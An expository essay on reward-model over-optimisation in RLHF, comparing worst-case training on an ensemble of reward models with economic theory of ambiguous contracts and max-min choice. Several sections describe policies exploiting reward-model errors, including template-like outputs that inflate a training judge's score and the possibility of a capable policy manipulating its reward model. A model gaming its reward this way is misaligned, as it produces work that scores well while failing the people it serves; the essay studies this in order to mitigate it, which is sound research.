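# Worst-case optimisation over an ensemble of reward models, compared with ambiguous contracts

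## Over-optimised reward models and worst-case choice

Developers of large language models want helpful answers and faithful summaries, but no program can check these qualities directly. They therefore collect human judgements of sample responses, train a reward model to predict those judgements, and then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The reward model contains errors, and a language model trained against it for long enough tends to find responses that score well because of those errors. One remedy is to train an ensemble of several reward models for the same task and reward the language model with the lowest of their scores, in the hope that they will not all overrate the same response.

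Economists have a long-standing theory of choice by the worst case. A recent branch of contract theory applies it to a worker who faces several possible pay schemes and judges each action by the scheme that pays least for it. The worker's problem has much the same mathematical form as worst-case optimisation over an ensemble of reward models, so results about one may carry over to the other.

### From comparisons to a policy

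The raw material of a reward model is a set of comparisons. An annotator, who may be a person or another AI system, reads a prompt x and two responses, y and y′, and marks the better one. The usual statistical model of such choices goes back to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. It gives every response a number r(x, y) and makes the chance of a preference depend only on the difference between two numbers:

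P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))))

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point gives a 73 per cent chance of winning, and a lead of two points 88 per cent. To fit the reward model, developers take a language model, give it an output that produces a single number, and adjust its weights to minimise the average of −log P over the annotators' choices. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) trains its reward models with this pairwise logistic loss. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt does not change it, and the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary. This does no harm when there is only one reward model, but it matters when the scores of two reward models are compared to find the lower one.

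The language model under training is a policy, which for every prompt is a probability distribution over responses. Write π for the policy, π_ref for the reference policy (the model as it stood before reward training) and r̂ for the learned reward. Developers look for the policy that maximises

average of r̂(x, y) over the policy's responses − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the responses that the trained policy gives. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part; with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The second term is the KL penalty, and its weight β sets the price of straying. The problem has an exact solution, which Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, take as their starting point:

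π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r̂(x, y)/β)

Training thus multiplies the reference probability of each response by the exponential of its score divided by β, so any error in the score is exponentiated too. If the reward model overrates one response by half a point, the error multiplies that response's odds against an accurately scored rival by about 1.6 when β = 1 and by about 148 when β = 0.1.

A simpler way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the language model's weights unchanged. The developer draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. This too defines a policy, and if no scores tie, its KL divergence from the reference policy is log n − (n−1)/n. The derivation uses u, the fraction of reference responses that score below a given response. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1, while for the best of n draws it has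 density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under the second density, and the formula follows because log u averages −1/n there. The divergence grows slowly with n, from about 0.2 nats at n = 2 to 5.9 at n = 1,000 and 10 at n = 60,000.

### Over-optimisation

Economists call the general hazard Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (as worded in Gao, Schulman and Hilton, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, 2022). In reward models, the hazard is over-optimisation, in which further training raises the learned score while the true reward falls. The true reward, r*, is the quality that the developers want but cannot compute.

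An imperfect reward model does not always lead to over-optimisation. If r̂ exceeds r* by the same constant everywhere, it still ranks responses correctly, and *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that best-of-n sampling then does no damage however large n becomes. A small average error, however, gives little protection. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the field from a statistical standpoint, attributes the problem to how optimisation moves the policy, which can concentrate on responses whose error is large and positive even when the reward model is accurate on average over the comparisons it was trained on. A developer therefore needs to know how the reward model errs on the responses that training will favour, which are often ones no annotator has seen.

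Researchers had often observed over-optimisation before 2022 but had rarely measured it, because tracking the true reward through a training run takes many human judgements. Gao and his co-authors, then at OpenAI, replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they defined as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred, and set aside a tenth of the pairs for validation. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy from the GPT-3 family against each one, by best-of-n sampling or by reinforcement learning. Because the gold model needs no human judgements, they could track both its score and the smaller model's score throughout optimisation.

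The learned score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, and R for the gain in gold score, two curves fitted the results:

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b·log d)

The coefficients a and b take different values for each method and each reward model. Roughly, a gives the rate at which optimisation pays off at first and b the rate at which the payoff decays. A little calculus locates the peaks. For best-of-n the gold score is highest at d = a/(2b), and at twice that distance the policy is back where it started. For reinforcement learning the peak lies at d = exp(a/b − 1), and all the gain has gone at a distance about 2.7 times as great. (The second curve has infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right very close to the start.)

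Gao and colleagues chose these forms after trying several, so a good fit to the data they already had would be weak evidence. Their stronger evidence is that the best-of-n curve, which they chose using results up to n = 1,000, still fit when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. Larger reward models gave smoothly smaller values of b, so the gold score fell later and more gently. Training on more comparisons also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, with almost the same gap between the two scores.

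When the team added a KL penalty to reinforcement learning, the gold score at any given distance from the reference policy did not measurably improve. The penalty only made the policy stop sooner, much as ending training early would. The team warned that this result might depend on their settings. If it holds more widely, a KL penalty limits how far the policy moves without steering it towards better responses. Any improvement in direction then has to come from the reward, which bears directly on the case for ensembles.

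Random noise in the reward model is not enough to explain why the gold score falls instead of levelling off. Suppose the learned score equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Then each extra point of learned score brings, on average, a gain in true reward equal to the true reward's share of the total variance. With equal variances the gain is half a point, so selecting for a higher learned score still raises the true reward on average. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Statisticians use the term coverage for how well the training data represent the policy's responses, and optimisation moves the policy towards responses that the data do not cover.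 It is also possible that the reward model picks up a feature that merely accompanies quality, so that selecting for it achieves nothing, or that a capable policy actively manipulates its reward model. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for manipulation and cautioned against extrapolating to models capable of it.

Because the gold reward model is not a person, the experiment measures the gap between a learned reward and the source of its labels, but not the gap between the labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues also noted that reward models correlate substantially with one another, which may make a gold model easier to imitate than a human annotator.

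### The problem with current models

Over-optimisation persists even though developers now have far larger reward models and more data. Aouad and colleagues repeated the 2022 design in September 2026 with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. For each reward model they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached at any n up to 8,192. This peak grew very slowly, in line with √(log M), which rises by only about 40 per cent over the experiment's 500-fold range of M. For the smallest reward model, √(log M) explains 99.2 per cent of the variation and log M explains 99.0 per cent, and the two can be told apart only with the larger reward models. Growth in proportion to √M fits much worse.

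The same authors prove a ceiling of this shape in a simplified model where the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Within a KL budget of K nats, no policy can gain more than

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the chance that a given response suits a given prompt. The reasoning behind the second term is short. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of 2M normal draws lies only about σ√(2 log 2M) above the average. This ceiling applies however the developer turns the comparisons into a policy. In the model, then, an ensemble fitted to the same comparisons cannot get past it, and can at most bring the policy nearer to the ceiling or keep it from sliding back after the peak. Real reward models do generalise from the responses they have seen to others that resemble them, which the independence assumption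 rules out, so the ceiling is a guide to the shape of the problem more than a hard limit.

Over-optimisation also occurs without a fitted Bradley–Terry model. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on medical questions. A small language model served as the training judge, scoring each response against a list of written criteria. Every 20 steps, a stronger model from another developer graded the same policy's answers on a separate medical benchmark. Both judges' scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 per cent. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. A fixed bias in either judge would shift its whole curve up or down, so it cannot explain why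 the curves moved in opposite directions. The stronger judge's own errors could have grown as the policy changed, but the late responses also became more uniform and template-like, which fits exploitation of the training judge better.

An alternative to an ensemble is to replace the reward model repeatedly, training each new one on fresh judgements of the policy's current outputs. Under the 2022 curve for reinforcement learning, splitting a run of length d into k such rounds adds b·d·log k to the final gold score, if the coefficients stay the same from round to round. However, *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) reports that updates brought a score-only reward model back into line with the expert model it imitated, but the policy over-optimised each updated version within 200 training steps. Reward models that also learned from the expert's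 written feedback resisted over-optimisation considerably better.

### Choosing by the worst case

The economic theory of caution begins with a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, a decision theorist at the RAND Corporation. He asked people to imagine two urns, each with 100 balls that are either red or black. Urn A holds 50 of each colour, while the mixture in urn B is unknown. A bet pays $100 if a ball drawn from a chosen urn has a chosen colour. Many people do not mind which colour they bet on, but for either colour they would rather draw from urn A. No assignment of probabilities fits these choices, because they imply that red and black each have a probability below one half in urn B, and the two probabilities must add up to one.

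Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler built a theory in which such choices are consistent. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986), Gilboa and Schmeidler suppose that a person with too little information to settle on one probability distribution keeps a set of them, C. The person values an act f by its lowest expected utility over the set,

V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

and picks the act for which this value is highest. This is the max-min rule. Suppose somebody thinks that urn B may hold anywhere from 40 to 60 red balls, and for simplicity measures utility in dollars. A bet on red from urn B is worth $40, since in the worst case there are 40 red balls. A bet on black is worth $40 as well, by a different worst case. Either bet on urn A is worth $50.

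The rule first averages over chance, separately for each distribution in the set, and then takes the minimum. Because of this order, hedging can raise the value of a bet. Suppose the same person tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to back in urn B. The chance of winning is now exactly one half whatever the urn contains, so the bet is worth $50, more than a bet on either colour alone. Someone with a single probability distribution could never gain from such a toss.

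Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that the rule is equivalent to a short list of conditions on preferences. Most are standard: the person can rank all acts consistently, small changes in probability do not cause jumps in preference, and an act that is at least as good in every circumstance is at least as good overall. Of the remaining two, one requires that mixing two acts with the same sure prospect never reverses their ranking, which is weaker than the corresponding condition in expected utility theory. The other, uncertainty aversion, requires that a mixture of two equally good acts be at least as good as either, as with the coin toss. Given these conditions, the person behaves as if judging each act by its lowest expected utility over some closed and convex set of distributions. Preferences determine that set uniquely unless the person is indifferent between all acts.

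The theorem shows that a cautious chooser can be coherent, but not that caution leads to good results, because it does not require the set C to contain the true distribution or to exclude absurd ones. Both conditions matter a great deal when the rule is used as an engineering device. The max-min rule is also more cautious than the behaviour that prompted it. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described people who do not expect the worst but act as if bad outcomes were somewhat likelier than their best estimates imply. Machine-learning researchers use "pessimism" for the whole range, from a small deduction when estimates disagree to taking the full minimum.

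Contract theory adds incentives. *Ambiguous Contracts* (Dütting, Feldman and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic principal-agent problem, in which a principal wants an agent to do some work but cannot see what the agent does. The agent picks an action i, which costs him effort cᵢ and leads to outcome j with probability pᵢⱼ. The principal sees only the outcome, so a contract is a list of payments tⱼ, one for each outcome, none of which may be negative. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected payment less cost, Σⱼ pᵢⱼtⱼ − cᵢ. Suppose hard work costs 2 and succeeds with probability 0.6, while idleness costs nothing and succeeds with probability 0.2. To make hard work worthwhile, the principal must pay at least 5 for a success, since hard work raises the probability of success by 0.4 and 0.4 × 5 just covers the effort. The agent then expects to receive 3 for work that costs him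 2. The ban on negative payments makes incentives expensive, because without it the principal could pay 4 for success, fine the agent 1 for failure and keep that surplus.

An ambiguous contract has a set of payment lists instead of a single one. The agent doesn't know which list will apply, so it chooses the action with the highest worst-case payoff (the max-min rule). A policy trained on the lowest score in an ensemble, as in the experiments of Coste et al. (2024), seems to be in a similar position, with reward models corresponding to payment lists and a KL penalty to the cost of effort. Does training on the lowest score stop the policy from exploiting the reward models' errors, and does contract theory show when?

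## Ambiguous contracts and the cautious agent

In the example of hard work and idleness, the principal had to pay an expected 3 for effort that cost the agent 2. Dütting and colleagues (*Econometrica*, 2024) show that if the agent follows the max-min rule, the principal can often avoid paying such a surplus by leaving the agent unsure which of several payment schemes will apply. She picks schemes that all pay the same on average for the action she wants, while every other action pays badly under at least one of them.

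### The model

The costs cᵢ, probabilities pᵢⱼ and non-negative payments tⱼ are defined as in the basic principal-agent problem. There are now n actions and m outcomes, and outcome j is worth rⱼ to the principal. Both parties know the costs, probabilities and worths. One action costs nothing and changes nothing, so the agent is free not to work. Under a payment scheme t, the agent's expected payment for action i is Tᵢ(t) = Σⱼ pᵢⱼtⱼ. The action's expected worth is Rᵢ = Σⱼ pᵢⱼrⱼ, and the principal keeps Rᵢ − Tᵢ(t).

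Facing a set τ of payment schemes, the agent values action i at

U(i | τ) = min over t in τ of Tᵢ(t) − cᵢ

The agent breaks ties in the principal's favour. Economists say that the contract implements the action he takes, or is incentive compatible for it. As with the bets on urns, he averages first and then takes the minimum.

The agent acts before anyone settles which scheme applies. His uncertainty may come from vague wording, as when a building contract asks for "superior materials", and a court, chance or the principal herself may resolve it. If the principal resolves it, her threat to use any scheme in the set is believable only if she has no favourite. The model therefore requires consistency, which means that the principal must earn the same under every scheme when the agent takes the action that the contract implements.

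The principal loses nothing by requiring consistency, which means that every scheme gives the same expected payment for the implemented action. If one scheme pays more than another for that action, she can multiply all the higher-paying scheme's payments by a number below one until the two expected payments agree. The agent's worst case for the implemented action does not change, because it already came from the lower-paying scheme, and his payments for other actions can only fall, so no other action becomes more attractive. Consistency also means that the agent is uncertain only about the expected pay for actions he does not take.

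### A worked example

A salesman covers two regions, north and south. Outcome 1 is no sale, worth 0 to his employer. Outcome 2 is a sale in the north and outcome 3 is a sale in the south, each worth 2. The numbers come from Dütting and colleagues, but the salesman is an added illustration.

| Action | Cost | No sale | Northern sale | Southern sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: stay at home | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
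| 2: work the north | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3: work the south | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 4: work both | 3/4 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The employer wants action 4, which always produces a sale. Suppose first that she offers a single scheme (t₁, t₂, t₃). Moving from action 2 to action 4 costs the salesman an extra 1/2 and replaces a half chance of no sale with a half chance of a southern sale. He will do it only if (t₃ − t₁)/2 is at least 1/2, so a southern sale must pay at least 1 more than no sale. Similarly, he will choose action 4 over action 3 only if a northern sale pays at least 1 more than no sale. The cheapest scheme that meets both conditions is (0, 1, 1), with an expected payment of 1. The salesman keeps a surplus of 1/4 and the employer earns 2 − 1 = 1. If she settled for action 2, a bonus of 1/2 for northern sales would be enough, but she would earn only 3/4.

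Now suppose the contract pays a bonus of 3/2 for sales in one region and nothing for sales in the other, but leaves unclear which region earns the bonus. The set contains the schemes (0, 3/2, 0) and (0, 0, 3/2). The salesman's payoffs, net of effort, are as follows.

| Action | Single scheme (0, 1, 1) | If the north counts | If the south counts | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
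| 2: work the north | 1/4 | 1/2 | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| 3: work the south | 1/4 | −1/4 | 1/2 | −1/4 |
| 4: work both | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The salesman earns an expected 3/4 from working both regions under either scheme, which equals the cost of working them, so he is indifferent between doing so and staying at home. Working a single region is now worse than either, because he fears he has picked the wrong one. The employer's profit rises from 1 to 5/4, and the whole increase comes out of the salesman's surplus.

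A single scheme has to deter all the unwanted actions at once, so the bonus that makes southern sales attractive also rewards a salesman who works only the south. With a set of schemes, the principal can use a different scheme to deter each unwanted action. This works because the agent follows the max-min rule and judges each action by the scheme that is worst for it.

### Which actions the principal can obtain, and at what price

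A single contract cannot implement an action if some mixture of other actions produces the same outcome probabilities at a lower average cost. Under any contract, the mixture would earn the agent the same expected payment as the action, so the agent would be better off choosing at least one of the actions in the mixture. Hermalin and Katz showed in 1991 that this is the only obstacle. Dütting and colleagues prove that an ambiguous contract can implement an action unless a single other action, rather than a mixture, has the same outcome probabilities and a lower cost.

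Suppose the salesman can guarantee a sale in the north with an effort of 1, guarantee one in the south with the same effort, or use an effort of 3 to make a sale that is equally likely to be in either region. No single contract will induce him to choose the third option, because he could get the same result with an effort of 1 by tossing a coin to pick a region. The schemes (0, 6, 0) and (0, 0, 6), which each pay 6 for a sale in only one of the regions, together induce him to choose it, because it earns an expected 3 under both, while concentrating on either region might earn nothing.

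Both sets pay for only one outcome per scheme, and such single-outcome schemes are always enough. If an ambiguous contract implements action i at expected payment T, it can be replaced with a set containing one scheme for each outcome j that action i can produce, which pays T/pᵢⱼ for that outcome and nothing otherwise. Action i still earns T under each new scheme, while another action i′ earns T · pᵢ′ⱼ/pᵢⱼ under the scheme for outcome j. The worst case for i′ therefore depends on the smallest ratio pᵢ′ⱼ/pᵢⱼ, which belongs to the outcome that is the strongest evidence for action i over i′. Each original scheme paid i′ an expected amount equal to T times a weighted average of these ratios, and that average cannot be below the smallest ratio. The worst-case payment for every alternative action is therefore no higher under the new set than under the original.

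This construction uses at most m schemes, one for each outcome. The principal also never needs more than n − 1, one for each alternative action, so the bound is min{m, n − 1}. (The published paper's introduction has "max", but the theorem and its proof give the minimum.) Some cases need this many schemes. Two are enough under the monotone likelihood ratio property, which means that costlier actions consistently make better outcomes relatively more likely. One scheme pays only for the best outcome that the wanted action can produce and deters cheaper actions, while the other pays only for the worst such outcome and deters costlier actions.

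The argument also gives the price of an action. With ρ for the smallest ratio pᵢ′ⱼ/pᵢⱼ, the agent prefers action i to a cheaper action i′ when T − cᵢ ≥ ρT − cᵢ′, which rearranges to

T ≥ (cᵢ − cᵢ′) / (1 − ρ)

The principal must pay the largest of these amounts over all cheaper actions. In the salesman's case, ρ is zero for every alternative, so getting him to work both regions costs her 3/4. In the example of hard work and idleness, hard work makes success three times as likely, so ρ is 1/3 and T is 3, which is no better than the original single contract. Ambiguity never helps when there are only two actions, because there is only one alternative to deter.

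### How much the principal gains

The ambiguity gap is the ratio between the principal's best profit with an ambiguous contract and her best profit with a single one. Dütting and colleagues show that if no outcome is worth less than zero to her, the gap can reach n − 1 but not exceed it. It cannot exceed n − 1 because no contract gives her more than the value an action creates, Rᵢ − cᵢ, and she can always secure at least 1/(n − 1) of the highest such value by paying the agent a well-chosen fraction of what each outcome is worth.

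If outcomes can be harmful, there is no limit to how many times more profitable an ambiguous contract can be than a single contract. Suppose success is worth r and each of two kinds of failure loses r. The agent can use either of two careless methods, which each take an effort of 10 and succeed half the time. When they fail, one always produces the first kind of failure and the other always produces the second. A careful method takes an effort of 20, succeeds with probability 0.6 and fails in each way with probability 0.2. A single contract has to pay 100 for a success, because 10 units of extra effort raise the chance of success by only 0.1, so the expected payment is 60. The best ambiguous contract pays 100 for one kind of failure or 100 for the other, so the expected payment is 20. The principal's profit is then 0.2r − 20 instead of 0.2r − 60. At r = 301 it is 40.2 instead of 0.2, about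 200 times as much, and for r between 100 and 300 only the ambiguous contract is profitable.

Because few employers would write a contract that rewards failure, Dütting and colleagues also study schemes in which better outcomes never pay less. The best set of contracts then consists of bonuses for passing a threshold, without telling the agent which threshold applies. Ambiguity can still raise the principal's profit, but the gain can be small. In one example with four actions and the monotone likelihood ratio property, profit rises from 21.4 to 21.5.

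A larger profit for the principal need not mean a better action. In another example, the agent can produce something worth 21 with an effort of 10, but the principal must pay him 20 to keep him from choosing a riskier action. With an ambiguous contract, she gets him to produce an equally valuable result with an effort of 11 and pays him exactly 11, which raises her profit from 1 to 10. Total value falls from 11 to 10 because the extra unit of effort produces nothing. She prefers the wasteful action because its outcome varies between two equally valuable results, which lets her use a different payment scheme to deter each alternative action. Ambiguity can also benefit both sides. In a case where the best single contract gives the principal 3 and the agent nothing, an ambiguous contract makes harder work affordable and gives the principal 4 and the agent 0.2.

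### A limited number of schemes

A contract with as many possible payment schemes as there are actions is hard to imagine in practice. *Succinct Ambiguous Contracts* (Dütting, Feldman and Rashti, 2025) works out what a principal can achieve with at most k schemes. To find the best contract for a given action, she divides the other actions into k groups. For each group, she finds the cheapest single scheme that deters the agent from every action in it, ignoring the other groups. She then adds a flat amount, the same for every outcome, to each cheaper scheme so that all the schemes have the same expected payment for the wanted action. This raises the pay for all actions equally, so their ranking doesn't change. She must then choose the best grouping.

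In one example from the work on ambiguous contracts, the agent has four possible actions. The action the principal wants costs the agent 2/3 and is worth 2 to her. With three payment schemes, each deterring one of the alternatives, she pays 2/3 and earns 4/3. With two schemes, one has to deter two alternatives, which takes an expected payment of 8/9. The other needs only 2/3, so she raises it by 2/9 to match, and her profit is 10/9. A single scheme would have to pay 4/3, leaving her 2/3, so she does better to pay nothing and accept an action that costs the agent nothing and is worth 1 to her.

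If no outcome is worth less than zero, k schemes always secure at least 1/(n − k) of the profit possible with an unlimited number of schemes. In some cases they secure no more than 1/(⌊(n − 2)/k⌋ + 1), where the brackets mean rounding down. With ten actions (n = 10) and four schemes (k = 4), the guaranteed share is one sixth, and the worst known case yields at most one third. At k = n − 2, one scheme short of the full number, both formulas give one half. Losing a single scheme can therefore halve the profit, because some scheme must then deter two actions that need different treatment. An efficient algorithm can find the best grouping for k = 1 and for k close to n − 1, but for most values in between the problem is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method is known and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

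### Schemes that leave no room for ambiguity

Some sets of schemes give the principal nothing to exploit. Dütting and colleagues call a class of schemes ambiguity-proof if, for every problem and every action, an ambiguous contract built from the class does no better than a single contract from it. They prove that this holds exactly when the class is ordered, so that of any two schemes in it, one pays at least as much as the other at every outcome. (Here payments depend on an outcome only through what it is worth to the principal.)

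One direction is easy to prove. In an ordered set, one scheme pays least at every outcome, so it is the worst case for every action. The agent therefore acts as if it were the only scheme, and by consistency the principal pays at least as much as she would if it were. Linear contracts, which pay the agent a fixed share of the value he produces, are ordered whenever no outcome has a negative value. For example, an agent who may receive 20 or 30 per cent of that value works as he would for 20 per cent.

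For the other direction, suppose one scheme pays a flat fee of 3 and the other pays half the takings, which can be 4 or 12. The schemes cross, because the flat fee is better for the agent when takings are low and worse when they are high. The agent can get takings of 4 for no effort, takings of 12 for an effort of 1, or, also for an effort of 1, a gamble that yields 4 with probability 3/4 and 12 with probability 1/4. The gamble pays him an expected 3 under both schemes, which leaves 2 after effort. Certain takings of 4 pay him least under the half share, which gives him 2. Certain takings of 12 pay him least under the flat fee, which leaves 2 after effort. All three actions tie in the worst case, so the two schemes together implement the gamble. No single contract of any form can do so, because the agent could reproduce the gamble by mixing the two certain actions at an average effort of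 1/4. The principal in this example would much rather have takings of 12, but the same construction works for any two schemes that cross, so contracts with both a variable base payment and a variable commission are not ambiguity-proof.

Economists have previously derived linear contracts by assuming a cautious principal who does not know what the agent can do. Here, their appeal is instead that they protect a cautious agent from a principal who would exploit his caution.

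### An agent who tosses coins

So far the agent has had to pick one action. Suppose the salesman can instead toss a fair coin, working the north on heads and the south on tails. He makes a northern sale with probability 1/4 and a southern sale with probability 1/4. Whichever region counts, his expected bonus is 3/8 and his effort 1/4, so the coin toss is worth 1/8. Working only one region for certain is worth −1/4, and working both (action 4) is worth 0. He therefore prefers the coin toss, and the ambiguous contract no longer implements action 4. To restore it, the employer must raise the bonus to 2, which makes action 4 and the coin toss both worth 1/4. Her expected payment is then 1, the same as under the best single contract.

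Dütting and colleagues prove that if the agent may choose any probability distribution over actions, then for every ambiguous contract there is a single contract that implements the same behaviour with the same payoffs for both sides. The proof treats the contract as a game in which the agent chooses a distribution over actions and an opponent chooses a payment scheme to minimise the agent's payoff. In the paper, the opponent may use any scheme that gives the implemented behaviour the same expected payment, but the proof also works with only weighted averages of the original schemes. Allowing averages does not change the agent's worst case, because an average of several payments is never below the lowest of them.

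John von Neumann's minimax theorem states that in such a game it does not matter who moves first. The most the agent can guarantee against every scheme equals the least the opponent can hold him to with a single scheme, called t̂ here. No action or mixture earns more than this amount against t̂, and the implemented behaviour earns exactly this amount, so t̂ alone implements that behaviour. In the salesman's case, with the bonus at 2, t̂ is the midpoint of (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2), which is (0, 1, 1), the original single contract.

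The decision theorist Howard Raiffa used the same coin in 1961 to criticise the choices that Ellsberg had described. He argued that anyone can hedge a bet on the unknown urn by tossing a coin to choose the colour, so there is no reason to pay extra for the urn with known contents. If Raiffa is right, a cautious agent can always protect himself, and the principal gains nothing from an ambiguous contract.

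One of several replies comes from Saito (2014), whose *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty* describes two ways to evaluate the coin. Raiffa considers each colour of ball in turn and finds an even chance of winning. One can also consider each side of the coin in turn. After heads the person holds a bet on red, and after tails a bet on black. Both bets have unknown odds, so the coin has not removed the uncertainty. Saito regards both views as legitimate and builds a model with a weight δ, between 0 and 1, for the person's belief that randomising removes the uncertainty. In this model, the coin toss is worth δ · 1/8 + (1 − δ) · (−1/4) to the salesman, which is above zero only if δ exceeds 2/3. If δ is at most 2/3, the employer still pays only 3/4. Above 2/3, her expected payment has to rise to 1/(2 − δ), which reaches 1 when the salesman is certain that the coin protects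 him (δ = 1).

Ke and Zhang (2020), in *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, also conclude that randomising may remove only part of the ambiguity, but they attribute this to timing. In their model, the person believes that nature settles some of the unknown probabilities before she acts and the rest afterwards.

The salesman must also commit to the result of the coin toss. If the coin comes up heads, he is due to work the north, which is again worth −1/4 in the worst case. If he reconsiders at this point, he will work both regions instead. The economist Sophie Bade uses the term "dynamic semi-consistency" for the assumption that people do not revise their beliefs after an independent random event such as a coin toss. Dütting and colleagues adopt this assumption for their main results because it rules out the kind of randomising that would invalidate them. Under full dynamic consistency,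 where people carry out their original plans, Bade finds that games between ambiguity-averse players have the same equilibria as games between players who hold ordinary probabilities. The theorem about randomising thus applies to an agent who commits to his probabilities in advance and compares average payments under each scheme.

Experiments suggest that people differ in this respect. Researchers often ask participants to make many decisions and pay for one of them at random. Anyone who treats the decisions as a single problem can use this as a hedge, much like Raiffa's coin. *Randomize at your own Risk* (Baillon, 2022) reports that about half of the ambiguity-averse participants did so, while the other half took each decision in isolation.

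Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, ran a more direct test in which each person made one decision. One urn held 49 white and 51 red balls, and another held 100 green and yellow balls in unknown proportions. A bet on white had a 49 per cent chance of winning, while tossing a coin to choose between green and yellow gave a 50 per cent chance, whatever the second urn contained. Some participants could choose only a colour. Others could also choose to have a third party toss the coin after the draw, and the experimenters would place the bet accordingly. Some people in each group first watched two short videos, one on Raiffa's argument and the other on the fact that the odds are unknown once the coin has landed.

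Without the coin option, 45 per cent bet on white, compared with 58 per cent after both videos. With the coin option, 37 per cent bet on white, compared with 23 per cent after both videos, when 55 per cent took the coin. The groups were small (54 to 60 people), and the researchers decided to compare the two settings only after seeing the data, but the difference after the videos is large. They estimate that up to 35 per cent of people are ambiguity-averse and would welcome a randomising device, because such people cannot randomise on their own and commit to the result. No standard theory of ambiguity aversion can explain why at least 23 per cent bet on white even when offered the coin.

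## How an ensemble of reward models resembles such a contract, and how it does not

Suppose an ensemble contains K reward models, r₁ to r_K, and a developer judges each policy by the lowest average score that any one of them gives it. Training then looks for the policy π that maximises

min over k of (average of r_k(x, y) over the policy's responses) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

A worker who follows the max-min rule maximises min over t in τ of Tᵢ(t) − cᵢ, which has the same form as the worst-case objective over an ensemble of reward models. A payment scheme assigns a number to every outcome, as a reward model does to every response. The worker's action determines how likely each outcome is, much as a policy determines how likely each response is.

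| Ambiguous contract | Training on the lowest score |
|---|---|
| Principal | Developer |
| Agent, who chooses an action | Policy, which training moves towards some distribution over responses |
| Outcome | Response to a prompt |
| Payment scheme | Reward model |
| Set of schemes | Ensemble |
| Cost of effort | KL penalty |
| Doing nothing, at no cost | Reference policy, with no penalty |
| What an outcome is worth to the principal | True reward |

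The table draws an analogy between two separate literatures, so a theorem about contracts applies to training only where training meets the theorem's assumptions. The analogy also fits only one way of using an ensemble. It doesn't fit if the developer takes the lowest score for each individual response, because the policy then faces what amounts to a single payment scheme. Another difference is that the cost of effort depends on the worker, whereas developers choose β and so decide how heavily to penalise the policy for straying.

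### Caution, money and knowledge

In the contract, the agent is cautious and the principal profits from his caution. The salesman with a bonus of 3/2 for sales in one unknown region works both regions only because he fears the worst. If he thought the two regions equally likely to count, he would expect 3/8 from working one of them, at a cost of 1/4, and would gain nothing from working both. He would then work only one region, and the contract would fail to make him work both.

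A policy needs no such attitude, because training raises whatever number the developer computes, whether that is the lowest score, the average or something in between. Many people in experiments do not behave as the max-min rule predicts, but this does not count against using the rule in training. During worst-case training, the software runs every reward model and passes on the lowest result, so the worst case affects the policy whether or not it "believes" in the threat. The salesman is eventually paid under only one scheme, and the other affects him only through his fear of it.

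The principal gains from ambiguity mostly by paying less in wages. The developer has no such saving to make, because adding 100 points to every score would cost the developer nothing and would not change the best policy. The ambiguity gap therefore has no counterpart in training.

Ambiguity can also help a principal by making new actions obtainable, but a developer does not need this help either. The exact solution for the trained policy, π ∝ π_ref · exp(r̂/β), also works in reverse. A developer who knew that the ideal policy was π† could obtain it with the single reward

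r(x, y) = β · log(π†(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

because substituting this reward into the solution gives back π†. The only requirement is that π† never gives a response that the reference policy could not give. One well-chosen reward can therefore do anything that an ensemble can. The difficulty is that nobody knows which reward to choose.

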